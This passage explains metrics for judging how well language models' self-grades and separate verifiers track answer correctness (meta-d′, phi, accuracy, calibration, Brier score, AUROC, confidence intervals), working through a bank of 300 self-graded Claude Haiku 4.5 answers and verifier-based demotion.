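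3. Divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the evidence behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost.

The ratio allows a fairer comparison between people who find the task easy and people who find it hard, but it doesn't remove every distortion. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment with 31 people, first using only the contrast level that each person had seen most often and then using all the levels. Task performance was about the same in both analyses, but including all the levels raised phi by 0.047 on average and the ratio by 0.178.

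Meta-d′ works on language models if the task has two responses. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks, including deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether it came from speech or writing. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Correcting for performance in this way could reverse a comparison. For example, DeepSeek's confidence on the positive/negative task had a higher AUROC (an alternative to the correlation) than Mistral's on the speech/writing task, but a lower ratio, 0.69 against 0.77.

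Free-form answers don't fit the method. A model that names a capital city isn't choosing between two responses, so the ratio has no d′ for its denominator. In an earlier version of his study, Cacioli treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two responses. He later withdrew the results because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also restricts meta-d′ to two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean are less strict, saying that relabelling the answers is possible in practice but may break the method's assumptions. Cacioli's objection seems decisive for the ratio, since a number that is always close to 1 can't distinguish a good self-grader from a bad one.

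Meta-d′ is also hard to apply to a separate verifier, because it compares a person's confidence with the evidence that person used to answer. A verifier that looks things up has evidence that the answering model never saw, so the model's performance doesn't limit how well the verifier can do.

Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory, the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that the score removes. It is 0 for a score that gives no information about correctness and 1 for a score that fully determines it, and it doesn't require a two-choice task. But it still depends on the base rate. For the verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, it is 0.40 when half the answers are correct and 0.27 when 5% are. It is also sensitive to mislabeled answers. Cacioli's original grading program often marked correct answers wrong when they were part of a longer sentence, and fixing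 this lowered the measure for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.33 to 0.21.

Someone choosing between verifiers can avoid much of the problem by running them all on the same bank. Asadolahi and colleagues ran six verifiers on one set of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the questions, the answering model and the base rate were the same for each. The verifiers can still differ in how readily they accept answers, so a comparison of their phi values should include s and f for each.

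## A worked case of 300 answers stored by an agent

Asadolahi and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answer factual questions and grade its own answers without seeing the correct ones. They ran this with three seeds, stored 100 answers from each, and pooled them into one bank of 300. Each record holds a question, the model's answer and the self-grade, which is 1 if the model judged the answer correct and 0 if it didn't. An answer with a self-grade of 1 counts as trusted. The researchers worked out which answers were correct only after the model had stored them.

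The stored self-grades had a correlation of 0.22 with correctness. To see whether separate verifiers would do better, the researchers ran six on the same stored answers and also combined three of them into panels.

### How well each verifier tracked the truth

Two of the verifiers used Haiku again and gave it no new information. One of these, resampling, puts the same question to the model several times and checks whether the answers agree, on the theory that answers the model has learned stay the same while guesses vary. The other, the adversarial judge, uses Haiku as a critic. Three more verifiers were OpenAI models of increasing size, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4, which judged the answers from what they had learned in training. The sixth verifier retrieved outside evidence and judged each answer against it.

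| Verifier | Corr(V, U) |
|---|---|
| Resampling Haiku | 0.10 |
| Adversarial judge (Haiku) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4, full model | 0.29 |
| Panel of the three GPT-5.4 models, mean score | 0.20 |
| Best possible panel of the same three | 0.42 |
| Retrieval | 0.76 |

The larger GPT-5.4 models did better than the smaller ones, but even the full model reached only 0.29. Averaging the three gave a lower figure than using the full model alone. The researchers then used the labels to find the best possible way of combining the three judges, which reached 0.42. A working agent wouldn't have the labels, so this is an upper limit on what these judges could achieve together. Asadolahi and colleagues attribute the panels' failure to mistakes the judges share.

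The three judges' unanimous verdicts were reportedly correct only 21% of the time. This figure presumably covers only the answers that all three accepted, since most answers in the bank were wrong and a unanimous rejection would usually have been right.

### Demoting suspect answers

A verifier whose scores correlate strongly with correctness should be able to improve the stored scores. To test this, the researchers changed a trusted answer's stored score from 1 to 0 whenever a verifier flagged that answer as probably wrong, then recomputed the correlation between the stored scores and correctness. They never raised a score, rewrote an answer or retried a question. They used the same procedure for every verifier, so any difference in the results came from which answers each verifier flagged.

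With retrieval as the verifier, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.81. As a benchmark, the researchers also used the labels themselves to decide which answers to demote, and this gave 0.97. The other verifiers achieved very little:

- the full GPT-5.4 model: 0.32
- resampling: 0.28
- the panel's mean score: 0.27
- the adversarial judge and GPT-5.4 mini: 0.25 each
- the panel's majority vote: 0.21
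- GPT-5.4 nano: 0.06

After demotion, an answer is trusted only if both Haiku and the verifier accepted it. The corrected scores could reach a correlation of 0.81, above retrieval's own 0.76, because Haiku had already rejected some of the wrong answers that retrieval would have accepted.

Nano made the scores worse, and so did random demotion. Demoting 123 trusted answers at random, as many as retrieval had demoted, lowered the correlation by 0.16. Random demotion leaves the share of correct answers among the trusted ones about the same, but moves most of the correct answers into the untrusted group. A verifier therefore has to choose better than chance just to avoid making the scores worse.

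### Rebuilding the table of counts

The correlations alone don't show how many answers were correct, or how many wrong ones Haiku trusted. Asadolahi and colleagues don't print the full table, but an appendix mentions that 144 of the 300 answers were trusted and that 15 of those were correct. We can use the correlation of 0.22 to work out how many of the 156 untrusted answers were correct, which is the only missing number. Their paper doesn't include this calculation.

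Let c be the total number of correct answers. Of the trusted answers, 15 were correct and 129 were wrong. Of the untrusted ones, c − 15 were correct and 171 − c were wrong. The numerator of phi, calculated from the counts as before, is

15 × (171 − c) − 129 × (c − 15) = 4,500 − 144c

Dividing by the denominator gives

**phi = (4,500 − 144c) / √(144 × 156 × c × (300 − c))**

The number of correct answers, c, must be at least 15. Phi is 0.239 when c is 15, 0.217 when c is 16, and 0.197 when c is 17. It keeps falling as c grows, so only c = 16 gives a phi that rounds to 0.22.

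| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (self-grade 1) | 15 | 129 | 144 |
| Not trusted (self-grade 0) | 1 | 155 | 156 |
| Total | 16 | 284 | 300 |

This table relies on a single rounded correlation, so it is worth checking against the other results. The researchers report how many answers retrieval, resampling and random choice each demoted, and how many of those answers were correct. Demoting by the labels would remove all 129 wrong answers from the trusted group. We can use the rebuilt table to predict the new correlation in each case.

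| What chose the answers to demote | Demoted | Correct answers among them | Still trusted | Correct answers among those | Predicted correlation | Published correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 123 | 0 | 21 | 15 | 0.807 | 0.81 |
| The labels | 129 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0.967 | 0.97 |
| Resampling | 81 | 4 | 63 | 11 | 0.278 | 0.28 |
| Random choice | 123 | about 13 | 21 | about 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

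All four match. The prediction for retrieval uses the earlier calculation with 21 trusted answers instead of 144: (300 × 15 − 21 × 16) / √(21 × 279 × 16 × 284) = 4,164/5,160, or 0.807.

Even with the labels, a procedure that only lowers scores can't bring the correlation to 1, because Haiku had rejected one of its own correct answers and that answer's score would have to be raised.

The researchers also report the effect of carrying out only some of retrieval's 123 demotions. A quarter of them raised the correlation by 0.06, half by 0.13 and three quarters by 0.26, and the rebuilt table gives the same figures. Most of the gain comes late because correct answers are so rare that a few dozen trusted wrong ones are enough to keep the correlation low. In the rebuilt table, three quarters of the demotions leave 37 wrong answers trusted alongside the 15 correct ones, and the correlation is only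 0.48. The last 31 demotions leave six wrong answers trusted and add another 0.33.

### What the counts say about the self-grade

Haiku accepted 15 of its 16 correct answers, so its sensitivity s was 0.94. It also accepted 129 of its 284 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate f was 0.45. The gap between them, 0.48, is much larger than one might expect from a correlation of 0.22.

The reason is the mismatch between how many answers Haiku accepted and how many were correct. It accepted 48% of the bank, but only 5.3% of the bank was correct. The formula for the ceiling on phi gives

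√[(0.053 × 0.52) / (0.48 × 0.947)] ≈ 0.25

so 0.22 is close to the most that any grader could reach while accepting 144 of these answers. With the same s and f in a bank where half the answers were correct, Haiku's self-grades would have had a correlation of 0.53.

Haiku's self-grade distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, rejecting more than half of the wrong answers and only one of the right ones. But it was still a poor guide to this bank, because 90% of the answers that Haiku accepted were wrong.

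A base rate of 5.3% is low but plausible for difficult trivia. Epoch AI's benchmark page *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists a score of 13% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Asadolahi and colleagues don't name the source of the questions in their main bank, but they took those in a separate bank of 50 answers from SimpleQA. Apparently only four of those 50 answers were correct, since ranking them by the labels puts only four correct answers in the top ten. Epoch AI's highest listed score on SimpleQA Verified is 94%, so a bank of answers from a stronger model might instead have very few wrong answers to catch.

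The low base rate also makes the verifiers' correlations harder to interpret. If the full GPT-5.4 model had given yes/no verdicts, it could have reached a correlation of 0.29 by being far too lenient, accepting all 16 correct answers and 104 wrong ones. It could also have reached 0.29 by missing most of the correct answers, accepting only five of them and ten wrong ones. The researchers don't report how many answers each verifier accepted, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

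A verifier's usefulness for demotion depends on how it does on the answers that Haiku already trusts. Resampling had a correlation of only 0.10 over the whole bank, yet it improved the stored scores more than the adversarial judge, which had a correlation of 0.22. Among the 144 trusted answers, resampling kept 11 of the 15 correct ones and removed 77 of the 129 wrong ones, a correlation of 0.20. But this advantage is fragile. If resampling had removed two more correct answers in place of two wrong ones, the stored scores would have ended up slightly worse than they began. The researchers say that the differences among the weaker verifiers are probably noise.

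### What an agent would retrieve

In a simple model by Asadolahi and colleagues, an agent retrieves a memory with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the memory's stored score and a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. If T is 0.25, for example, the agent is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to retrieve a particular trusted memory as a particular untrusted one.

Applying this to the rebuilt table gives a rough idea of what the correlations mean in practice:

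| Stored scores | Correlation with correctness | Share of retrieved memories that are wrong, for T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's self-grades | 0.22 | 90% |
| After demotion by retrieval | 0.81 | 42% |
| After demotion by the labels | 0.97 | 26% |

An agent that ignored the scores would retrieve a wrong memory 95% of the time, so the self-grades help only slightly. Even with a correlation of 0.81, the agent can still retrieve many wrong memories. Only six of these are trusted, but the 278 untrusted ones are so numerous that the agent sometimes retrieves them too. A smaller T would make this less frequent. The calculation leaves out how closely each memory matches the new question, which most agents take into account.

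The demotion experiment ends with the stored scores. The researchers did not have Haiku answer new questions using the corrected bank, but they did test an agent's later performance in a separate experiment with database queries.

Other work suggests that a misleading lesson a model writes into memory can affect its later choices even when better evidence is available. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which cites the Haiku study as one reason to examine this, tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools, one more reliable than the other. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model then saw both tools' full track records and chose a tool. With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant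 fact. The effect was large for some models and small or absent for others. The experiment tested written lessons, not scores, so it doesn't confirm the Haiku results.

### A leniency figure that doesn't fit

The most prominent number that Asadolahi and colleagues report for Haiku is its leniency, the share of its own wrong answers that it accepted, which is the self-grader's f. Haiku's leniency was 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.35. Leniency was 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.41 for the full GPT-5.4, each grading a bank of its own answers.

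But in the rebuilt table, Haiku's leniency is 129/284, or 0.45. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a leniency of 0.31 would mean Haiku trusted about 88 of the 284 wrong answers, 41 fewer than the published counts imply. The researchers describe both sets of figures as pooled over three seeds and don't explain the discrepancy.

The headline figure may come from a larger bank of Haiku's answers. With the usual formula for a proportion, an interval as narrow as the one reported requires somewhere between 330 and 510 wrong answers, and this bank had only 284. The researchers have released their code and a record of each stored answer, so someone could check. Until then, 0.45 is the figure to use with the verifier results and the demotion experiment, because it comes from the same counts. With a leniency of 0.31 and everything else unchanged, the self-grade's correlation would have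 been 0.30 instead of 0.22.

### Is retrieval just an answer key?

For a factual question, finding the relevant evidence often means finding the answer. If retrieval amounts to looking up the answer, its good performance is unsurprising, and an agent with the same documents could have answered correctly in the first place.

The counts give this objection some support. Among the 144 trusted answers, retrieval flagged 123 of the 129 wrong ones and none of the 15 correct ones, so it disagreed with the labels on only six. Asadolahi and colleagues say little about where the verifier's evidence came from. If the labels relied on the same documents, this agreement would overstate the verifier's accuracy.

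The researchers anticipated the objection and gave three replies. First, they meant the comparison to show a difference between kinds of evidence, not to establish how good a verifier has to be. Second, less accurate checks can also work. In their database experiment, the check used only the question, the query and what happened when the query ran, and about 90% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Third, their formula for the benefit of correcting scores applies to any verifier, however accurate. The benefit depends on how well the verifier tracks the truth and on whether its mistakes resemble the self-grader's.

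They also tested whether their criterion could pick the best verifier in advance, by applying it to two of the three seeds and then measuring the benefit of demotion on the third. Each time, the criterion selected retrieval, which was also the best verifier on the remaining seed. This suggests the result is consistent, but it doesn't answer the objection, because retrieval was so far ahead of the others that almost any sensible criterion would have chosen it.

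The researchers tested nothing between the best possible panel, at 0.42, and retrieval, at 0.76, but the rebuilt table gives some idea of what a verifier in that range might do. Suppose it flagged 103 of the 129 wrong answers that Haiku trusted, or four in five, and mistakenly flagged two of the 15 correct ones. That would leave 39 trusted answers, 13 of them correct, and raise the correlation between the stored scores and correctness from 0.22 to 0.48. So a verifier much less accurate than an answer key could still more than double the correlation, although two thirds of the answers it left trusted would be wrong.

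## How the correlation differs from accuracy, calibration and AUROC

The correlation of 0.22 between Haiku's self-grades and correctness is only one way to summarise those 300 answers. Asadolahi and colleagues don't publish accuracy, calibration error or AUROC for the bank, but all three can be calculated from the counts in the rebuilt table. The self-grades have poor accuracy, very bad calibration and a respectable AUROC.

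### Accuracy

The accuracy of a yes/no verifier is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. When Haiku graded its own 300 answers, it accepted 15 correct ones and rejected 155 wrong ones, so its accuracy was 170/300, or 56.7%. A program that rejected every answer would have an accuracy of 284/300, or 94.7%, but the correlation between its verdicts and correctness would be undefined.

In terms of the shares that determine phi,

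**accuracy = ps + (1 − p)(1 − f)**

With p at 0.053, almost all the weight falls on the second term. A verifier can therefore reach high accuracy by rejecting nearly every answer, even if it rejects all the correct ones. After demotion by retrieval, the stored scores classified 293 answers (97.7%) correctly. That is only three percentage points better than rejecting everything, although the correlation had risen to 0.81. If most answers in a bank are correct, a verifier can instead reach high accuracy by accepting everything.

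Accuracy is still the right measure of how often a verdict will be right, provided that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the base rate stays the same. It should be compared with the accuracy of always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect", whichever is higher.

### Calibration

We can read a calibrated score as a probability. For example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

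A verifier that gave every answer in Haiku's bank a score of 0.053 would be perfectly calibrated, because that share of the answers is correct, but it would be useless for picking out the correct ones. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same point about a forecaster who never changes the forecast.

Suppose a verifier gives 0.98 to every correct answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. The correlation is 1, but anyone who takes 0.97 as a probability will trust wrong answers. If half the answers are correct, the ECE is 0.495, almost the same as if the verifier had scored every answer 1. Servajean and Servajean use a similar example, with 100% and 99%. They argue that calibration and a link to correctness both matter when a model reports its confidence to a user, because users misread a badly calibrated number and learn nothing from one unrelated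 to correctness.

The ECE also depends on the bins, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns. Suppose the same verifier scores 1,000 answers, of which 980 are correct. With a separate bin for each of its two scores, the ECE is 0.039. With a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average score almost exactly matches the share of correct answers, so the ECE is only 0.0002.

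Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that rescaling the scores afterwards can often fix calibration, whereas getting a model to rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably typically requires changing the model or its training. Replacing 0.98 with 1 and 0.97 with 0 would make the verifier in the example perfect. Rescaling couldn't help the verifier that always answers 0.053, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

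### The correlation of a calibrated score

If a score is calibrated, its correlation with correctness depends only on how widely the scores spread around the base rate. The derivation is short:

1. Among the answers with score v, a share v is correct, so the average of V × U for those answers is v². Over the whole bank, the average of V × U is therefore the average of V².
2. For the same reason, the average score is p. The covariance is the average of V² minus p², which is the variance of V.
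3. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves SD(V)/SD(U).

Squaring this gives

**Corr(V, U)² = Var(V) / Var(U)**

where Var(U) is p(1 − p). Suppose half the answers in a bank are correct, and a calibrated verifier gives 0.8 to half of the bank and 0.2 to the rest. The variance of its scores is 0.09 and Var(U) is 0.25, so the correlation is √0.36, or 0.6. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be only 0.2.

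The variance and average of the scores are easy to compute without labels, but this formula gives the correlation only if the scores are calibrated, and checking that requires labels. The verifier that uses only 0.98 and 0.97 has a correlation of 1 even though its scores have almost no spread.

The formula also links the correlation to the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between V and U, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains:

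**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the share of correct answers among those that received it. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and a calibrated score has a reliability of zero.
- Resolution measures how much the share of correct answers differs from one score to another. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that it equals the variance of the recalibrated scores, which replace each score with the share of correct answers among those that received it.
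- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the Brier score of a verifier that always gives the base rate.

For a calibrated score, the resolution is Var(V), so the squared correlation equals resolution divided by uncertainty. It is also the fraction by which the verifier improves on the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. For an uncalibrated graded score, resolution divided by uncertainty is an upper limit on the squared correlation. For a yes/no verdict, the squared correlation always equals this ratio, because recalibrating a score with two values can't change the size of its correlation.

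### The Brier score of Haiku's self-grades

If we treat Haiku's self-grades of 0 and 1 as probabilities, their Brier score is 0.433, which is the share of answers graded incorrectly. To recalibrate the grades, we replace each one with the share of correct answers among those with that grade, which is 0.104 for a grade of 1 and 0.006 for a grade of 0.

A different split of the Brier score shows what this changes. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, writes it as the sum of three terms that are never negative:

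**Brier score = (SD(V) − SD(U))² + 2 × SD(V) × SD(U) × (1 − Corr(V, U)) + (average V − average U)²**

The first term penalises scores that vary more or less than correctness does, the second penalises a correlation below 1, and the third penalises scores that are too high or too low on average.

| Score | Spread term | Correlation term | Average term | Brier score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
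| Self-grade, 0 or 1 | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.433 | 0.22 |
| Recalibrated self-grade | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.053 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | undefined |

(The terms in the first row don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Recalibration cuts the Brier score by almost nine tenths but doesn't change the correlation. Haiku still gives its higher scores to the same 144 answers, though those scores are now better calibrated. The new Brier score of 0.048 is only about 5% lower than the constant score's, and that 5% is the square of the correlation, 0.22. A low Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the uncertainty term.

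The correlation term also shrinks to a tenth of its former size because it includes the spread of the scores, so it can't be used in place of the correlation itself.

### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off changes.

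Haiku's bank has 16 correct answers and 284 wrong ones, which make 4,544 pairs. The correct answer has the higher self-grade in 2,325 pairs and the lower one in 129, and the other 2,090 are ties. The AUROC is (2,325 + 1,045)/4,544, or 0.74. For any yes/no verifier, the calculation simplifies to

**AUROC = (1 + s − f) / 2**

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.74 sounds much better than a correlation of 0.22. An AUROC of 0.74 is also fairly typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds that most AUROCs lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

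The two numbers differ so much because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Every pair it compares contains one correct answer and one wrong one, no matter how many of each the bank holds. If the bank held ten copies of every wrong answer, every pair would appear ten times and the AUROC would still be 0.74, but the correlation would drop from 0.22 to 0.07.

AUROC ignores the base rate, which is useful when that rate is arbitrary or differs between banks for reasons unrelated to the verifier. For example, a stronger answering model leaves fewer wrong answers in its bank, and that alone would change the correlation. AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores, which is useful when the numbers have no agreed meaning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. One of the scores it studies is the confidence that models state in words,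 which is often badly scaled. The other is the agreement among a few sampled answers, which can take only a few values.

Someone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer could not tell from an AUROC of 0.74 that 90% of the answers Haiku trusted were wrong. Even at a moderate base rate, an AUROC in this range is less useful than it seems. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. The share of correct answers withheld drops below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or more.

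Because AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, a correct answer that scores 0.01 above a wrong one counts the same as one that scores 0.9 above it, so AUROC doesn't show whether a verifier's scores are bunched together. But AUROC handles ties better than gamma does. The verifier that accepted one correct answer and rejected the other 999 answers had a gamma of 1 but an AUROC of 0.501.

### Rescaling the scores of 50 answers

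Rescaling can repair calibration, and Asadolahi and colleagues tested whether it can also repair an agent's inflated self-grades, using their bank of 50 answers to SimpleQA questions. They tried five kinds of rescaling that need no labels, such as subtracting the average or stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, and two that must be fitted to the labels.

| Scores | Spearman's correlation | AUROC | Correct answers in the top ten |
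|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-grades | −0.08 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Rescaled without labels, all five ways | −0.08 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the labels | +0.08 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to the labels | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ranking by the labels themselves | +1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The second row was certain in advance. All five rescalings are monotone, and all three measures depend only on the order of the scores.

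Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve whose slope and position are fitted to the labels. A rising curve would have kept the order of the scores and left the AUROC at 0.41. Instead, the AUROC became 0.59, which is 1 − 0.41, and Spearman's correlation changed sign, exactly as they would if the order were reversed. Higher self-grades went slightly more often with wrong answers, so the fitted curve almost certainly sloped downward and reversed the ranking. The change, which Asadolahi and colleagues call a marginal improvement, came from learning which end of the scale was better and added no information about any particular answer.

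Isotonic regression fits a step function, usually one that never decreases, and gives every answer on a step the same new score. This merges neighbouring scores into ties, which can raise the AUROC without adding information about individual answers.

The bank holds only four correct answers, too few to show that the self-grades were worse than guessing. Moving one correct answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.25. A random ordering would leave all four out of the top ten about 40% of the time.

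The argument against rescaling doesn't depend on these 50 answers, because two answers with the same score stay tied under any rescaling, even if one is correct and the other is wrong. In the bank of 300, all 144 trusted answers had a self-grade of 1, so only outside evidence could separate the 15 correct ones from the rest.

### Disagreements between the measures in real models

A medical experiment gives a clear example of accuracy and AUROC diverging. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote short descriptions of imaginary patients whose symptoms suggested either an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems caused by depression. Each model chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Excluding the deliberately ambiguous cases, each model had 108 trials (36 patients, each presented with three versions of the prompt).

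| Model | Correct diagnoses | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | undefined |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 0.873 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |

Accuracy here is the share of diagnoses that were correct, so in a bank of these answers it would be the base rate. The mini model made fewer mistakes than the nano model of the same generation, but its confidence scores distinguished its mistakes from its correct answers less well. The comparison rests on only four errors for mini and six for nano, and some of them may involve the same patient under different prompts. Nazzal also gives slightly different figures for gpt-4.1-nano elsewhere, 93.5% and 0.876, which imply seven errors. The ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

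gpt-5.5 made no mistakes, so there are no pairs to compare, and the correlation is undefined as well. The Brier score can still be computed, and it is 0.063. All of it comes from underconfidence, since the model's average confidence was only 78.6% on diagnoses that were always right. A reader who saw only the Brier score could therefore think that the model's ability to recognise its errors had been tested.

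The nano model was also underconfident. In the results where its accuracy was 93.5%, its Brier score was 0.077. A constant confidence of 93.5% would have scored better, at 0.061, even though the model's AUROC was good. Despite being underconfident overall, the model was overconfident when moderate signs of Alzheimer's appeared alongside conflicting ones. In those cases it was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%.

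With yes/no verdicts, three measures can each rank a different model first. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asked commercial models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer. The paper doesn't report phi or AUROC for these models, but its published percentages are enough to calculate both.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes, I know" | Accuracy of the yes/no reply | Phi | AUROC |
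|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | **0.25** | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | **90.7%** | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.21 | **0.66** |

Gemini's replies are the most accurate, mainly because it usually answers correctly and nearly always says yes. All three models would have had higher accuracy if they had said yes every time. Claude has the highest AUROC because it said no to almost half of the questions it got wrong, compared with 23% for GPT and 12% for Gemini. But only 18% of Claude's noes were for answers that were actually wrong, compared with 46% of GPT's, and phi takes this into account while AUROC doesn't.

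Researchers who train a verifier can also end up with a high AUROC but poor calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating whether an answer was correct, using 347,496 worked answers collected from six models. Methods that read the text of the reasoning had the highest AUROC, 0.672, while methods that modelled how its steps were connected had the lowest ECE, 0.148. In early trials, tuning for AUROC alone often gave very bad calibration, so the researchers tuned for a weighted mix of the two.

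Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off. It may be less fundamental than that, since a monotone rescaling can improve the calibration of the best-ranking method without changing its AUROC. But the rescaling has to work on both the training questions and the test questions, which came from different datasets.

AUROC ignores the base rate, but easy questions still affect it, so it isn't a pure measure of the grader either. Across the models and tasks that Servajean and Servajean tested, the AUROC of a model's confidence had a Spearman's correlation of 0.9 with its performance on the task.

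The choice of measure matters when a person can overrule the model. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for how often the person's final choice is right, assuming that the person makes the best use of the model's confidence. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time alone. By this formula, a model that is right 80% of the time with an AUROC of 0.64 raises this to 81%. A model that is right only 70% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.92 raises it to 84%, because the person can better tell when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers then had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, with help from simulated assistants, and report that a less accurate assistant could lead to better decisions.

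### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, so the choice depends on what someone needs to know about the verifier:

| Question | Measure | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How closely do the scores follow correctness in this bank? | Correlation | It changes with the base rate and with how many answers the verifier accepts |
| How often is the verdict right? | Accuracy | A constant verdict does well if nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong |
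| Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of being correct? | Calibration, for example ECE | A constant score can pass, and the result depends on the bins |
| How far are the stated probabilities from what happened? | Brier score, next to p(1 − p) | It is low for almost any cautious score if correct answers are rare |
| Do correct answers usually score above wrong ones? | AUROC | It ignores how many accepted answers are wrong |
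| How likely is an accepted answer to be correct? | Share of accepted answers that are correct | It holds only for the base rate of the bank |

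## How many answers and how many seeds are needed

Haiku's self-grades had a correlation of 0.22 with correctness in one bank of 300 answers. Another 300 answers to similar questions would have given a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval is the usual way to show how different. If a verifier gives yes/no verdicts and correct answers are rare, the total number of answers is a poor guide to the width of that interval.

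### Fisher's interval

The standard interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. An estimate of a correlation varies less from sample to sample when the true value is close to 1 or −1, so his method first moves to a scale on which the variation is about the same everywhere:

1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].
2. Subtract and add 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of answers.
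3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

With r = 0.3 and n = 320, z is 0.310 and the margin is 0.110, which gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.40. Stronger correlations need fewer answers for the same precision, and halving the width takes about four times as many:

| Correlation | Answers needed for ±0.1 | Answers needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 1,540 |
| 0.3 | 320 | 1,275 |
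| 0.5 | 220 | 865 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 200 |

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) reached a similar number by simulation in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* They looked for the sample size beyond which a correlation stays within a chosen distance of its true value as more data are added, and concluded that the sample size should approach 250 in typical cases. According to the notes to their corrected code, *corEvol*, a misplaced parenthesis had left that distance in units of r instead of the intended Fisher's z.

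Haiku's bank, with 300 answers, is larger than that. But the simulated data followed bell curves, whereas the bank has yes/no values. The bank also has only 16 correct answers (inferred from the published correlation), or about five per seed.

### When correct answers are rare

After retrieval had demoted 123 answers, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.81 with correctness, and Fisher's interval was 0.76 to 0.84. If retrieval had also demoted two of the 15 correct answers that it kept, the correlation would have been 0.73, which is outside the interval, even though only two of the 300 answers would have changed.

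The correlation from a single seed is even more fragile. If a seed has 100 answers, five of them correct, and the agent still trusts those five and two wrong ones after demotion, the correlation is about 0.84. If the agent also demotes one of the correct answers, the correlation falls to about 0.72.

A better standard error takes account of how strongly each answer affects the result. Let v and u be an answer's score and correctness after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Then calculate

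d = vu − r(v² + u²)/2

for each answer, and

**standard error of r = √(sum of d²) / n**

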